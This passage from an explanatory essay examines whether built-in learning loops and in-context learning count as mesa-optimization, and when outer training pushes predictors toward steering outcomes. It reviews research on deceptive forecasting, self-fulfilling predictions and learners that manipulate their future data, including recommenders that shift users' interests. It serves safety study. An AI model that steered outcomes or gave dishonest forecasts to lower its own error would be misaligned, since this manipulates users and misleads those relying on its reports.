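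Suppose W₀ is 0, η is 0.4, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true W is 2. The gradient step gives ΔW = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which yields the correct prediction of 6 for x = 3. If the examples were (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), the same step would give ΔW = 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5 instead of 6. A single step therefore works well only when η suits the size of the inputs.

Sun and colleagues later proved that linear attention is always equivalent to a step of batch gradient descent on its own keys and values, so the model doesn't have to learn the gradient step itself. Training still has to produce keys that hold the inputs and values that hold the labels, because the step solves the regression problem only under those conditions.

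Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces a layer that behaves much like their hand-built one. They trained a single linear attention layer on random problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input dimensions, and compared the two layers on 10,000 new problems. The layers made nearly identical predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in x. After a correction for scale, averaging their weights gave a layer that performed just as well, which would be unlikely if the two computed their answers in different ways. Both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

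The match is looser for deeper networks, which did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues described them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer to make the regression problem easier. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten additional numbers. A skeptical Alignment Forum essay, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that this leaves a lot of room to adjust GD++ until it fits. It also notes that the agreement was imperfect for networks with softmax attention, the kind that language models use.

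### Predicting the next element of a sequence

These networks learned regression because they were trained to do it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether next-token prediction, the objective used to train language models, also produces an inner learner. The tokens were vectors of numbers. In the simplest task, the vector after s was W*s plus some noise, where W* was a matrix chosen at random for each sequence.

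Their hypothesis was that the network fits a matrix Φ to the part of the sequence it has read, by reducing

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

and then applies Φ to the latest vector to predict the next. Each pair of neighboring tokens serves as one training example, with the earlier token as the input and the later one as the answer.

To do this, the network must first bring neighboring tokens together. The researchers tested for this with linear probes, which are simple regressions trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. After the first layer, a probe at position 50 could recover token 49 almost perfectly. In a harder task, each token showed only part of the system's state, so predicting well required several past tokens. In that task, the probes could recover tokens as far back as token 46.

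Later layers should then do the fitting. Probes could read the next vector more accurately from deeper layers and after longer contexts, as they could in almost any network that predicts well. A second probe looked for the current vector multiplied by (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where S contains the earlier vectors and λ sets a penalty on large weights. This probe is more informative because a network that wasn't solving a regression would have little reason to compute this product. MesaNet corrects its queries in the same way to reach the exact regression solution. The product was also easier to read from deeper layers, but probes can't show that later layers use the information they detect.

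Two other results support the hypothesis:

- In deep networks with linear attention, 16 numbers per attention head could stand in for 3,200 trained ones with almost no loss in accuracy. The researchers admit that the resulting formula is hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm.
- The error of a seven-layer softmax Transformer fell with context length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of their proposed algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network.

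The trained networks could also solve regression problems they had never trained on, presented as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, but their error rose before it fell. von Oswald and colleagues trace this to the first layer, which pairs every token with its neighbor, so it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also pairs y₁ with x₂, as if one predicted the other. An ordinary least-squares program given the same pairs made the same mistake. This is a milder version of the failure of the maze agent that went for red objects instead of doors, since the network competently pursues an objective that suited its training data but not the new task.

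### The mesa-layer

If a Transformer needs many layers to approximate a least-squares solution, a purpose-built layer might compute it in one. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, the mesa-layer. At each token, it solves the same problem as its successor, MesaNet (von Oswald et al., 2025), but without a forget gate. It stores the inverse matrix that the solution requires and updates it with a few extra multiplications per token, rather than running an iterative solver. These updates must happen one after another, which makes training slow.

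A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than seven-layer Transformers. In small language models trained on the Pile, mesa-layers gave lower perplexity than linear attention. The researchers treat the strong results on synthetic data as further support for their hypothesis, but the support is indirect, because a regression solver should do well on sequences generated by a linear rule whether or not ordinary Transformers contain such a solver.

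The layer's name caught the attention of AI safety researchers. One forum commenter joked that capabilities researchers had taken a cautionary tale as a blueprint. Another welcomed the layer, arguing that it is better to understand and engineer mesa-optimization than to have it emerge mysteriously. A third doubted that such layers would give much control over what the whole network ends up optimizing for. A fourth suggested that researchers might one day edit the internal training set directly, for example to remove the influence of unwanted examples.

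The doubt about control is reasonable, since the learned keys and values determine what the layer fits here too. For the same reason, editing the internal training set is more promising, though it would require knowing what those keys and values represent.

### When training arrives at plain gradient descent

Experiments can show that some trained networks match gradient descent, but they don't show when to expect this. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) answered that question mathematically for a very simple case in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. Their network has one linear attention layer and simplified starting weights. Its inputs are sequences without noise, in which each coordinate evolves separately and keeps its magnitude.

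They proved that training converges to a model that performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the regression loss if the first vector's distribution meets a certain condition, which holds, for example, when the vector's coordinates are independent with mean zero.

Even then, the learned optimizer can be poor. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the predictions average only one fifth of the correct values, however long the context. As in the example with two pairs of numbers, this happens because the layer has a single step size, but the right step size depends on how large the inputs are. With long contexts, training settles on a step size of 1/(5σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the coordinates. The prediction for a coordinate of size σ is then one fifth of the correct value, and only a coordinate of size 2.24σ gets the right prediction. If the first vector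 has one nonzero entry, always of the same size, a single step size suffices and the predictions become correct.

Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates their condition. They proved that training on these sequences does not produce plain gradient descent. In simulations, the network seemed to learn a version of it that rescales and mixes the coordinates. So even in a one-layer network trained on linear sequences, the learned algorithm depends on the training data.

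### Language models trained on ordinary text

Natural text is much further from these conditions. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* gives the example of a prompt that lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. No regression on the prompt could produce "Berlin". The answer is already stored in the model, and the examples only indicate what kind of answer is needed.

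In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether in-context learning works by gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text. They compared the model's answers when its prompt contained up to eight examples with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The order of the examples also affected in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

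These results count against the claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against a hidden learner like the one found in the small networks, which would adjust a model held only in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole network or a single layer's value matrix, and they acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model. They also argue that the hand-built layer needs key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, unlike those in real models. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the product of the two matrices matters, so much denser matrices can perform the same step.

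Other studies of pretrained models give the gradient-descent account little support. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found low similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, although a variant of gradient descent adapted to the order of the layers usually matched better. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different attention heads in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. This fits the example of the capitals, where the model needs to recognize a task rather than learn one.

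More recently, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that reading a context has the same effect on a Transformer block's output as a particular change to the block's weights. As the context grows, these changes form a sequence of gradient steps. This does not settle the matter in favor of gradient descent, because the theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, and the researchers point out that any sequence of additions can take this form. The change from W to W + G is a gradient step of size h if the loss is defined as −trace(GᵀW)/h, and the loss can be defined anew for every step. The paper's more meaningful evidence is that the implied weight changes resembled those of real fine-tuning, in networks trained on linear regression.

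If softmax Transformers already performed the equivalent of gradient descent on their context, adding real gradient steps should help them little. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that such steps lowered the loss over a document by 5–20% in softmax-attention and diffusion language models, but by less than 1% in hybrids with linear attention. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the hybrids' recurrent state, which already adapts to the context. The models also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of the mechanism, but it suggests that the hybrids' built-in inner loops do something that softmax attention had not fully learned to do.

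### What these papers call mesa-optimization

von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a toy model of the 2019 idea and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting. Even the label is disputed. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the earlier regression study, records two opposite reactions. One commenter, davidad, called the study strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real. Another, nostalgebraist, replied that the network has the gradient step for one particular loss wired in and could not take a different objective. If that were enough to make something an optimizer, the commenter argued, every program would be one, since we can always find some function that its behavior maximizes.

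Whichever of them is right about the word, the process is very different from the planner that Hubinger and colleagues feared. It chooses among matrices and scores them by how well they fit tokens the network has already read. As with the line fitted to past wheat prices, the score doesn't include the effects of the prediction. However, the network can infer from a short history how an unfamiliar system behaves, which is an ability a planner would need.

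A process that scores outputs would be a step closer to planning. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and their scores. They proved that attention with suitable weights can combine these examples much like REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely the more reward they earned. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, but real language models did shift toward the high-scoring examples. The prompt supplies these scores for outputs the model has already produced, whereas a planner would have to estimate for itself what a future output would lead to.

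## Whether a built-in learning loop is a mesa-optimizer

Engineers wrote the learning algorithm in a TTT layer, whereas training found it in the small Transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied. Whether this stops the layer from counting as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly we read the 2019 definition, which Hubinger and colleagues spread over several paragraphs. The definition requires an internal search through a space of possibilities, guided by an objective that is explicit in the network, and it requires that training produce the optimizer. It also says that programmers do not directly specify the objective.

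### The definition applied to a TTT layer

The inner loop is a smaller version of the training algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues count as optimizers, so it would be odd to count ordinary gradient descent as a search but not the inner loop.

The search is very short, though, because the layer takes one gradient step per token and never compares two settings of the weights on the same token. Demski's essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* places strategies on a continuum that runs from brute-force search to iterative methods such as Newton's, then to calculus, which finds a solution directly, and finally to lookup tables. A TTT layer belongs somewhere near Newton's method, and the original mesa-layer belongs nearer to calculus because it computes the best weights from a formula. So the mesa-layer arguably searches less than the TTT layer, even though it solves its inner problem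 completely and the TTT layer takes only a single rough step. Demski proposes not drawing a line anywhere on the continuum.

The search space consists of settings of the fast weights. Each setting is a different function from queries to vectors, which can loosely be called a "policy" or "strategy", two of the examples in the 2019 definition. But Hubinger and colleagues also define the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting between possible *outputs*, and the inner loss selects between settings of the fast weights without evaluating the network's output.

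The objective is explicit in the sense that an engineer can identify it. A delta-rule layer computes the error v − Wk and multiplies it by the key. It never computes its loss, the squared error, but one line of algebra shows that this update reduces it. Researchers who suspect an objective in a trained network, by contrast, have to look for it with probes.

The clause about training fails. Von Oswald and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that a network acquires in training, "as opposed to being inherent to the model", and by that usage a TTT layer is plainly not one. Training does decide how much the loop runs, since it sets the step sizes and could push them close to zero. A toy model in the 2019 paper suggests why it would not. The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, and gives the total effort per task as

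(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the effort available in training, N is the number of different tasks, x is the optimization the trained model does when it runs, and f(x) is the training effort needed to find a model that can do this. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and finding a 20-bit optimizer takes 2,000. With 1,000 tasks, tuning fixed behaviors gives each task 10 bits of optimization, while finding the optimizer gives each task 8 + 20 = 28. With one task, tuning fixed behaviors gives 10,000 bits, while finding the optimizer gives 8,020. The designers of a TTT layer have already built most of the optimizer, which removes most of f(x), so training favors using the loop whenever texts differ enough for adaptation to help.

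The loop's objective only partly qualifies it as a mesa-optimizer. Programmers specify the form of the inner loss, and training supplies the keys and values used in it.

### Built-in optimizers in the founding paper

Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in tree search, as an example of what a neural network optimizer might look like. TreeQN estimates how much reward an action will bring by searching through internal representations of the states that could follow. Their second example, Universal Planning Networks, has built-in gradient descent, which a TTT layer also uses. They treat both as systems that perform optimization, but note each time that the optimization is there by design. They then cite work in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms, to argue that training could produce such an agent from scratch. The two examples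 show what kind of algorithm they had in mind, but don't settle whether a system with a built-in optimizer counts as a mesa-optimizer.

Other passages use the term more loosely. To prevent misalignment, Hubinger and colleagues propose pairing a hard-coded optimization algorithm with a model trained to predict the base objective. They say this may let programmers specify or train the mesa-objective directly, and they call the result a mesa-optimizer. Their conclusion considers a future in which mesa-optimizers rarely arise "and we do not develop them on purpose", which implies that people could do so. The paper therefore supports both the strict reading, through its definition, and the looser one, through these passages. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger acknowledged that other people might come to use the paper's terms differently.

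The outer loop of a TTT layer trains a learner, so it matters that Hubinger and colleagues, in their section on meta-learning, distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, the task itself is to produce a good optimizer, whereas in mesa-optimization the model optimizes because this helps with some other task. A TTT layer is closer to mesa-optimization in this respect, because its outer loop scores next-token prediction and doesn't reward a low inner loss.

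*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) described two meta-learning projects, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* and *RL²*, as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The first trained a network that could solve very varied environments without retraining, which its developers took as a sign that the network ran its own learning procedure. The second trained a reinforcement learning algorithm that, according to its developers, was itself doing reinforcement learning. Like a TTT layer, these inner learners adapt while the slow weights stay fixed, but nobody wrote their learning procedures, which were used to choose actions.

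### A specimen, a safeguard or a component

The best argument for calling the loop a specimen of mesa-optimization comes from the paper's mathematics. Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relation between the two objectives, for an ideal mesa-optimizer, as

θ* = arg max E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects parameters θ by how well the resulting policy π_θ scores on the base objective, while the policy is whichever one scores best on the mesa-objective. Replacing the policy with the fast weights, and the mesa-objective with the inner loss (with its sign reversed), gives an idealized TTT network. In both cases, training selects the inner objective only by its results, so it can produce any objective that happens to work. This problem was hypothetical in 2019, but researchers can study it in a working TTT network. Earlier networks also had built-in optimizers,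 including TreeQN, Universal Planning Networks and DeltaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues describe as hardwired to take one gradient step per time point.

Others could reply that the paper's warning doesn't fit a designed optimizer with a known loss. One of the two dangers it describes is optimization that nobody intended, and engineers put this loop in deliberately. The paper also lists hard-coded optimization among the possible remedies, because training is less likely to produce its own optimizer if the designers supply the algorithm and the learned part supplies only the objective. A TTT layer fits this description closely. There is also some evidence that such layers already do part of the work of adapting to a document, since extra gradient steps on the document helped softmax Transformers much more than hybrids with linear attention.

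But a built-in optimizer can only replace optimization of its own kind. A hard-coded tree search may make it unnecessary for training to produce a planner, but a memory that fits values to keys does not. The danger that an optimizer pursues the wrong objective also remains. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even a model trained to predict the base objective is underdetermined outside the training data, and the keys and values of a TTT layer have no such target. More generally, the 2019 paper's arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers rest on certain assumptions. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* rejects the common inference that no alignment problem will arise inside the model where these assumptions fail, because the lack of an argument for danger doesn't show that the model is safe.

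Both views concern whether the layer is a mesa-optimizer. In the 2019 paper, however, a mesa-optimizer is a whole network, so the candidate would be the language model that contains the layer.

A network that contains an optimizer is itself an optimizer only to the extent that the inner search determines what the network does. A chess program counts as an optimizer, even though its tree search is just a component, because it plays the move that the search ranks highest. In a TTT network, the inner search determines what the memory holds, and later layers may use, ignore or reverse what they read from it. On this reading, which fits the paper best, the layer is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but whether the network around it is a mesa-optimizer depends on how the network picks its outputs.

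### Selection, control and steering

Even as an optimizer, the loop is unusual. *Selection vs Control* suggests that one way to distinguish selection from control is that selection resembles offline computation, where only the final result matters, while control resembles online computation, where every intermediate choice counts. Demski uses gradient descent as an example, saying that one would hesitate to train a neural network inside live code that serves users, because the code has to work acceptably from the start and gradient descent can make a network much worse before it makes it better.

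TTT layers can use their memory at every token because the outer loop has trained the starting weights and step sizes to make it useful throughout. The inner loop goes through the text only once, and a badly stored fact stays in the weights until later updates or a forget gate remove it. The inner loop therefore uses a selection method under the conditions of a controller. It can adjust only the layer's own memory.

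*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* extends the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, while a mesa-controller is any trained strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, with or without search. Demski argues that the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the harm comes from what a system causes. This seems right, and it makes the search clause less important than the 2019 definition suggests. After others objected that the new term covers every competent system, Demski added that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. A system that answers each question well but ignores what follows does not steer the world in any direction, even if it is misaligned. The inner loop is myopic in this way, since each step reduces an error on tokens that have already arrived, but we can't assume that the network is too.

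A commenter on the essay asked whether the search in a system like AlphaGo would have to be emergent to count as mesa-optimization, and whether "mesa-optimizer" is still a useful name for a policy that receives a gradient update every minute or every hour. A TTT layer receives one every few tokens, or even every token. It therefore differs little from a model in continued training, except that the updates change only the fast weights and are discarded when the text ends.

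*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a scenario in which programmers write the inner algorithm themselves. This algorithm learns, models the world, plans and acts, while an outer part monitors it and sends rewards or other signals to steer it. Byrnes believes the human brain works roughly like this, with the subcortex steering the neocortex, and expects that people could write such an algorithm faster than a blind search would find it. But they could not write the goal directly into the algorithm, because a system meant to make paperclips has no concept of a paperclip until it has learned for a while. They would have to steer it toward the goal as it learns. By default, they would not know what it was aiming for at any given time, even though they wrote the algorithm.

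This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a loop must be safe because its code is known. The comparison with TTT layers partly holds. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes Byrnes's picture of the brain as a learning machine that can learn almost anything and a steering subsystem that determines what it has to learn. Similarly, the slow weights determine what the fast weights have to learn by supplying keys and values.

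But Byrnes's learner plans, and the resulting inner alignment problem depends on that planning. For example, someone who avoids a drug for fear of addiction foresees that a signal from the subcortex would give them a new goal, and acts to prevent it. An inner loop cannot do this, because its update rule neither predicts later tokens nor influences which ones arrive. Byrnes reserves the word "optimizer" for algorithms that at least sometimes use foresight to search over actions, so the inner loop isn't an optimizer by his definition. Training also differs, because a steered optimizer might run for a single long episode, whereas a TTT memory starts afresh with each text and the outer loop trains on a great many texts.

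### Fitting weights and choosing actions

A machine learning lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists test-time training and search as separate ways to use a trained model. Test-time training updates the model with new data, while search keeps the model fixed and looks for the best answer to a query. Hubinger and colleagues would call both search, and their broad use of the term causes much of the confusion over TTT layers.

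Suppose a delivery agent reads a log in which the north road took 30 minutes and the south road 20. A linear memory with a separate key for each road ends up storing 30 and 20. The inner loop searches over pairs of numbers and scores them by their distance from the recorded times. A planner would choose between the roads based on when the parcel would arrive. To deliver the parcel as early as possible, it would read both numbers from the memory and take the south road. If the customer wanted the parcel as late as possible, the planner would take the north road, using the same memory and inner loss.

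*Selection vs Control* notes that a controller that contains a search typically has a model of its environment, and can choose only as well as this model allows. A TTT memory could be part of such a model, in which case it would make a planner more capable without doing any of the planning.

Where the search came from is a separate matter from what it searches over:

| System | Searches over | Scores by | Source of the search |
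|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer | Fast weights | Error on keys and values from text already read | Designers |
| Transformer trained on regression | Linear rules, held in its activations | Error on examples already read | Training |
| TreeQN | States that actions could lead to | Estimated reward | Designers |
| The planner feared in 2019 | Plans | Predicted outcomes | Training |

The debate over the label is mostly about the last column, but the second and third columns matter more for safety. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* identifies long-term planning as the component that most increases the probability of bad results. A planner that engineers install could do more damage than a regression algorithm that emerges from training, even though only the latter satisfies the clause about training.

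### What an explicit loop allows one to inspect

Hubinger and colleagues hoped for interpretability methods that would show whether a system is optimizing, what it is optimizing for, and which information it uses. For the inner loop, reading the code is enough to answer the first and third questions. The loop optimizes, and it uses only the keys, the values, the current fast weights and the coefficients that control each update.

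An engineer can therefore log every update, recording the error, the step size and the size of the change to the memory for each token. The size of the change would show where in a text the layer stored the most. An engineer could also save the whole memory at several points in a conversation and compare the copies. Qwen3.8's delta-rule layers have roughly 145 million fast weights, so each copy would take up about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

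With a linear memory, one can even calculate how much of the current content came from each token. Unrolling the delta rule gives token i's contribution after T tokens:

βᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ (I − βᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁kᵢ₊₁ᵀ) … (I − β_T k_T k_Tᵀ)

Each later factor is the share of the old content that an update leaves in place. If the layer has a forget gate, the product also includes the gate's factors. In the earlier example, the key 1 came first with the value 2 and then with 5, and with β = 1/2 the memory ended at 3. The first token contributes 0.5 of this and the second contributes 2.5. A deep memory such as the one in Titans does not divide into contributions from each token as cleanly.

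A built-in learning loop is also simple to ablate. Researchers can set the step size to zero for a chosen sentence, which keeps it out of the fast weights, and check whether the network's answer changes. The test needs a control, such as skipping an unrelated sentence of the same length. To ablate an optimizer that emerged in training, researchers would first have to find it, and probes alone can't show that a network uses what they detect.

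One can reset the fast weights to their starting values at any time, which erases everything the layer stored from the text. A hybrid model still has information from the text in its attention caches, however, and the reset does not remove any behavior that the outer loop trained into the slow weights.

A more basic limit of the log is that the keys and values have no labels. A small error shows that the layer can return a certain vector, but not what that vector means to the rest of the network. In LaCT, reversing the gradient during training did no harm, so even the direction of the inner loss is weak evidence of what the layer is for. The inner loss could also look normal if the network planned in its other layers, because that loss measures only how well the memory matches the values.

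## Whether a reconstruction loss can produce a goal about the world

The argument that the inner loop has no goal about the world is that each gradient step treats the key and value as fixed and ignores how the fast weights may affect later text. Suppose two conversations have contained exactly the same tokens so far, but in one the user will do whatever the network suggests, and in the other nobody is reading. The layer makes the same update in both, so the update's consequences can't be the reason for it.

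This covers a single step, but a long run of steps might still drift toward weights that make later text easier to reconstruct. Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* explains why gradient training does not favor such a drift. Suppose a network could make the next question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the current one. The gradient on the current question weakens the patterns that gave the worse answer. The gradient on the next question strengthens whatever patterns took advantage of the easier question, and these need not be the patterns that made it easy. Demski compares the patterns that take advantage to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for the worse answer. Manipulation could survive if the same patterns happened to both make the next question easier and take advantage of it, but Demski considers this fragile. In a TTT layer,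 such a pattern would also have only one text in which to grow before the fast weights reset.

### A forecast that changes the price

The argument is easiest to test in a case where outputs do affect later inputs. Suppose a service publishes a price forecast p and traders respond to it. The price then has mean 1 + 0.5p and variance (p − 5)², so a higher forecast raises the price, and a forecast near 5 makes it steadier. The expected squared error is

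(0.5p − 1)² + (p − 5)²

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the mean price, and the second is the variance of the price itself.

A *tracking* forecaster treats each observed price y as given. Its gradient is 2(p − y), which averages p − 2. With a step size of 0.5, following this average moves the forecast from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and it settles at 2. A *steering* forecaster accounts for its own influence on the price and minimizes the whole expression. The slope of that expression is 2.5p − 11, which is zero at a forecast of 4.4.

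| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean price | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Steering | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The steering forecaster is wrong by 1.2 on average, but it steadies the market so much that its total error is much lower. The two slopes differ by 1.5p − 9, the term that accounts for the forecast's effect on the market. At p = 2 this term equals −6, so a higher forecast would reduce the error, but the tracking forecaster never computes it.

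Both forecasters influence the price, but only the steering one chooses its forecast because of that influence. Suppose traders change their habits so that a forecast near −5 now makes the price steady. The tracking forecaster stays at 2, although its error rises to 49, while the steering forecaster moves to −3.6. The tracking forecaster would follow a change in the mean price whether or not its own forecasts had caused it. The inner loop of a TTT layer tracks in the same way.

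### Self-fulfilling predictions

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its use, like the forecast of 2. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once each model's effect on the data is counted, like the forecast of 4.4.

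In one of their examples, a prediction changes the bias of a coin. If we set their two constants to 0.2 and 0.25, the stable model predicts one side with a probability of 77%, and that side comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model predicts 90%, which raises the true probability only to 80%. This prediction is overconfident, but its squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not change too much in response to the model. But a stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable points reach the largest possible performative error.

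A tracker can also do harm without any goal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers respond, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% causes a run with that same probability. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last forecast caused, forecasts that start below 60% converge to 10% and those that start above 60% converge to 90%, so the starting forecast can determine whether a run becomes likely.

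Oesterheld and colleagues mainly study forecasters that take into account their own influence on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if it rewards honest forecasts when the forecasts don't affect the outcome, as does the logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the usual training loss of language models. They prove that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not honest. For questions with two outcomes and limited influence, a scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small, but no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

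In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine forecasters that adjust their predictions without optimizing how those predictions affect the outcome. They show that such a forecaster can settle only where its prediction matches its belief. They think training on historical data could produce this kind of forecaster, because no prediction can change data that already exist. They prefer it to one that steers the outcome because it reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose among self-fulfilling predictions to suit a goal of its own.

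We cannot tell from a predictor's accuracy whether it shapes the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes.

AI safety researchers debated the same problem after Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine trained to predict anything. John_Maxwell argued in a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), that the machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a box that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would identify that box as the machine itself.

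One objection was that training favors simple models, and it is simpler for a network to reuse its prediction machinery when modeling itself than to store the same information twice. Another was that if models' predictions affected the data used to score them, training would select models that find self-fulfilling predictions. The commenter who raised this objection agreed that a machine trained only on data it cannot affect, and then frozen, probably would not behave this way.

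The discussion also raised a case that is hard to classify. Suppose a person often does what the machine predicts. Predictions that work well as suggestions make the person's behavior more regular, and the machine then learns the new regularities. Over time, the person and the machine settle into a self-fulfilling pattern, although the learning algorithm never searched for one. We may likewise have to study a language model with a memory together with its user to predict how a conversation will develop.

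### How an outer loop can turn a tracker into a steerer

Treutlein and Hudson warn that an outer search could undo the protection. If we search over learning algorithms and score each one by its total loss over an episode, the search will select for algorithms that use their influence to lower that loss.

If the price forecaster's inner loop fits the forecast to y + c instead of y, where c is a slow weight, the forecast settles at 2 + 2c. An outer loop that measures the real squared error in the market would learn c = 1.2, which brings the forecast to 4.4, even though each inner update still only fits a target it treats as given. In a TTT layer, the value matrix could serve as c, because it determines what the inner loop learns to produce.

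If the outer loop trains on a fixed record of old prices instead, the forecast cannot affect them. Any nonzero c adds c² to the expected error, so the outer loop learns c = 0. The inner loss has the same form in both cases, and the learned c differs only because of whether the forecast can affect the prices.

With c frozen at 1.2, the forecaster resembles the thermostat. If traders changed their habits so that forecasts near −5 made the price steady, the forecaster would stay at 4.4. Only further outer training would move c to −2.8. The forecaster therefore has a goal about the world only together with its outer loop.

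### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether outer loops bring out this behavior. They built two very simple tasks in which a learner can improve its performance either in the intended way or by changing the data it later receives.

In the prediction task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both have mean zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if one of the predictions is above 0.5, the other number has no variance at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error at the next step.

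In the other task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but costs a full point at the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's learning rule to count only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect.

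With ordinary gradient methods, the learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave up current performance to improve their later data, although neither the loss nor the inner learning rule had changed. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

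Part of the explanation is that the outer loop can optimize for rewards further in the future than the inner loop can. When Krueger and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if the algorithm added up rewards over more than one step. But population-based training led to cooperation even when it acted after every step. The researchers suggest that it also responds to a correlation between cooperation and current reward, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to have a higher reward now.

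This second effect can occur without an outer loop. Without one, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially prepared starting point.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the task at every step. If a learner makes its future data easier, another learner gets the benefit. Swapping nearly removed the unwanted behavior in both tasks, but with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

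The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article raised users' interest in similar ones and affected which users came back. The outer loop selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. These recommenders became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, they caused larger changes only when that accuracy was above about 60%, so only fairly capable systems seemed to respond to the incentive. The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can amplify them but doesn't measure how strong they are on real platforms.

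In the comments on *Partial Agency*, one commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms would favor models that sacrifice present performance for future performance. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. Population-based training, an evolutionary algorithm, did favor such models in these small tasks.

Like Krueger and colleagues' setup, a TTT network has a short-sighted inner learner and an outer loop that selects by results. But population-based training copies the learner's trained parameters, so it can select directly for parameters that change the data, while a TTT layer discards its fast weights after each text. More importantly, Krueger and colleagues' outer loops scored learners on data the learners had influenced, which ordinary language model training does not do.

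### Outer training on fixed text and on reward

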